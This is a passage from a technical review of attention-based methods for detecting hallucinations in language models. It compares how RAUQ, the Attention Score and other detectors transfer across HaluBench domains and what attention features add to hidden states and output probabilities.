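In the RAUQ experiments, the Attention Score outperformed all 15 other methods on summaries for both instruction-tuned models. It averaged 0.23 for Llama and 0.32 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, its highest for any task. If the code treats higher self-attention as a sign of confidence, the more faithful summaries had higher self-attention, whereas Sriramanan and colleagues found a weak tendency in the opposite direction on RAGTruth's summaries.

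### Transfer between domains

A detector chosen on one kind of text often has to work on another. Volodichev and colleagues tested how well detectors transfer between the six sources in HaluBench, using Qwen3-8B to read answers it had not written. In the largest source, HaluEval, correct answers were mostly short names and hallucinated ones mostly long sentences, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.97. Before testing, they matched the two classes at every answer length, which reduced the AUROC of word count on HaluEval to 0.50.

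Their version of the Attention Score averages only over the response and uses labelled examples to choose one layer. The table compares choosing the layer on the tested domain with choosing it on the other five. RAUQ needs no labels and is the same in both cases.

| Tested domain | Attention Score, layer from the same domain | Attention Score, layer from the other five | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
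| CovidQA | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| PubMedQA | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| FinanceBench | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DROP | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| HaluEval | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The Attention Score's best published AUROC among these tests is 0.88, on HaluEval, and matching by length makes that result less likely to be an artefact. The result doesn't carry over to the other five domains, where the AUROC averages 0.55 with the layer that worked best on HaluEval.

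The choice of layer can even reverse how the score ranks the same texts. On RAGTruth, the AUROC is 0.65 with the layer chosen on PubMedQA and 0.42 with the layer chosen on FinanceBench. Each domain has only 138 to 166 test examples, and the typical 95% interval is about ±0.09, so small differences in the table mean little, but a gap of 0.23 on the same examples is harder to attribute to chance.

RAUQ and INTRYGUE lost at most 0.01 on average when moved to new domains. Both use output probabilities as well as attention; INTRYGUE scales the uncertainty of the next-token distribution by the strength of attention sinks. The detectors that use attention alone lost more: 0.04 for the sink strength by itself, 0.05 for the Attention Score, 0.06 for TOHA and 0.15 for a version of Lookback Lens. Output probabilities may make RAUQ and INTRYGUE more stable, but INTRYGUE still scored between 0.38 and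 0.41 on DROP, a set of reading questions that often require arithmetic, and no method exceeded 0.53 on FinanceBench's questions about company filings.

Trained classifiers have the same problem. In the RAUQ paper's experiments, Lookback Lens had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.495 when trained on data from the tested dataset and 0.166 when trained only on other datasets. Binkowski and colleagues also found that their attention classifiers lost accuracy on new question-answering datasets, and the Laplacian version lost about as much as the others. The AUROC of 0.69 to 0.85 for per-head log-determinants therefore applies to new questions from the dataset used for training, and a detector for a different kind of text would probably need new labels.

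### What attention adds to hidden states and output probabilities

A forward pass already produces hidden states and output probabilities, so attention statistics are worth extracting only if they add useful information. Volodichev and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on each kind of signal and on their combinations, using three benchmarks and four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They represented the hidden states by means and standard deviations from one middle layer, compressed to 64 numbers, so they did not test the Hidden Score.

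In all 12 pairings of benchmark and model, the classifier with the best F1 score used some attention features. Many of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance with 150 to 546 independent groups of test examples, so the researchers corrected their significance tests for the 12 comparisons:

| Attention features added | Signals already in use | Pairings with a significant gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
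| Seven inexpensive statistics | Output probabilities | 4, all on RAGTruth |
| Seven inexpensive statistics | Hidden states | 2, both on RAGTruth |
| Seven inexpensive statistics | Both | 0 |
| Sink scores from every head | Hidden states | 2, both on HaluBench |

The sink scores produced their largest gain on HaluBench with the 8-billion-parameter model, where F1 rose from 0.742 to 0.791 and AUROC from 0.846 to 0.881. No addition significantly lowered F1. Attention can therefore add information that this summary of the hidden states lacks, but the benefit depends on the benchmark. The low-compute statistics bring no clear gain when both other signals are already included.

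These gains do not come from the Attention Score. The logarithm of the self-attention weight was one of 22 candidates for the low-compute set, but the selection procedure dropped it because it added too little to the other attention statistics. The seven statistics that remained describe how concentrated each token's attention is and how much of it goes to the first token. Volodichev and colleagues made this selection on one benchmark with one model, averaging over heads that copy earlier text, so the self-attention weight might still be useful in other heads.
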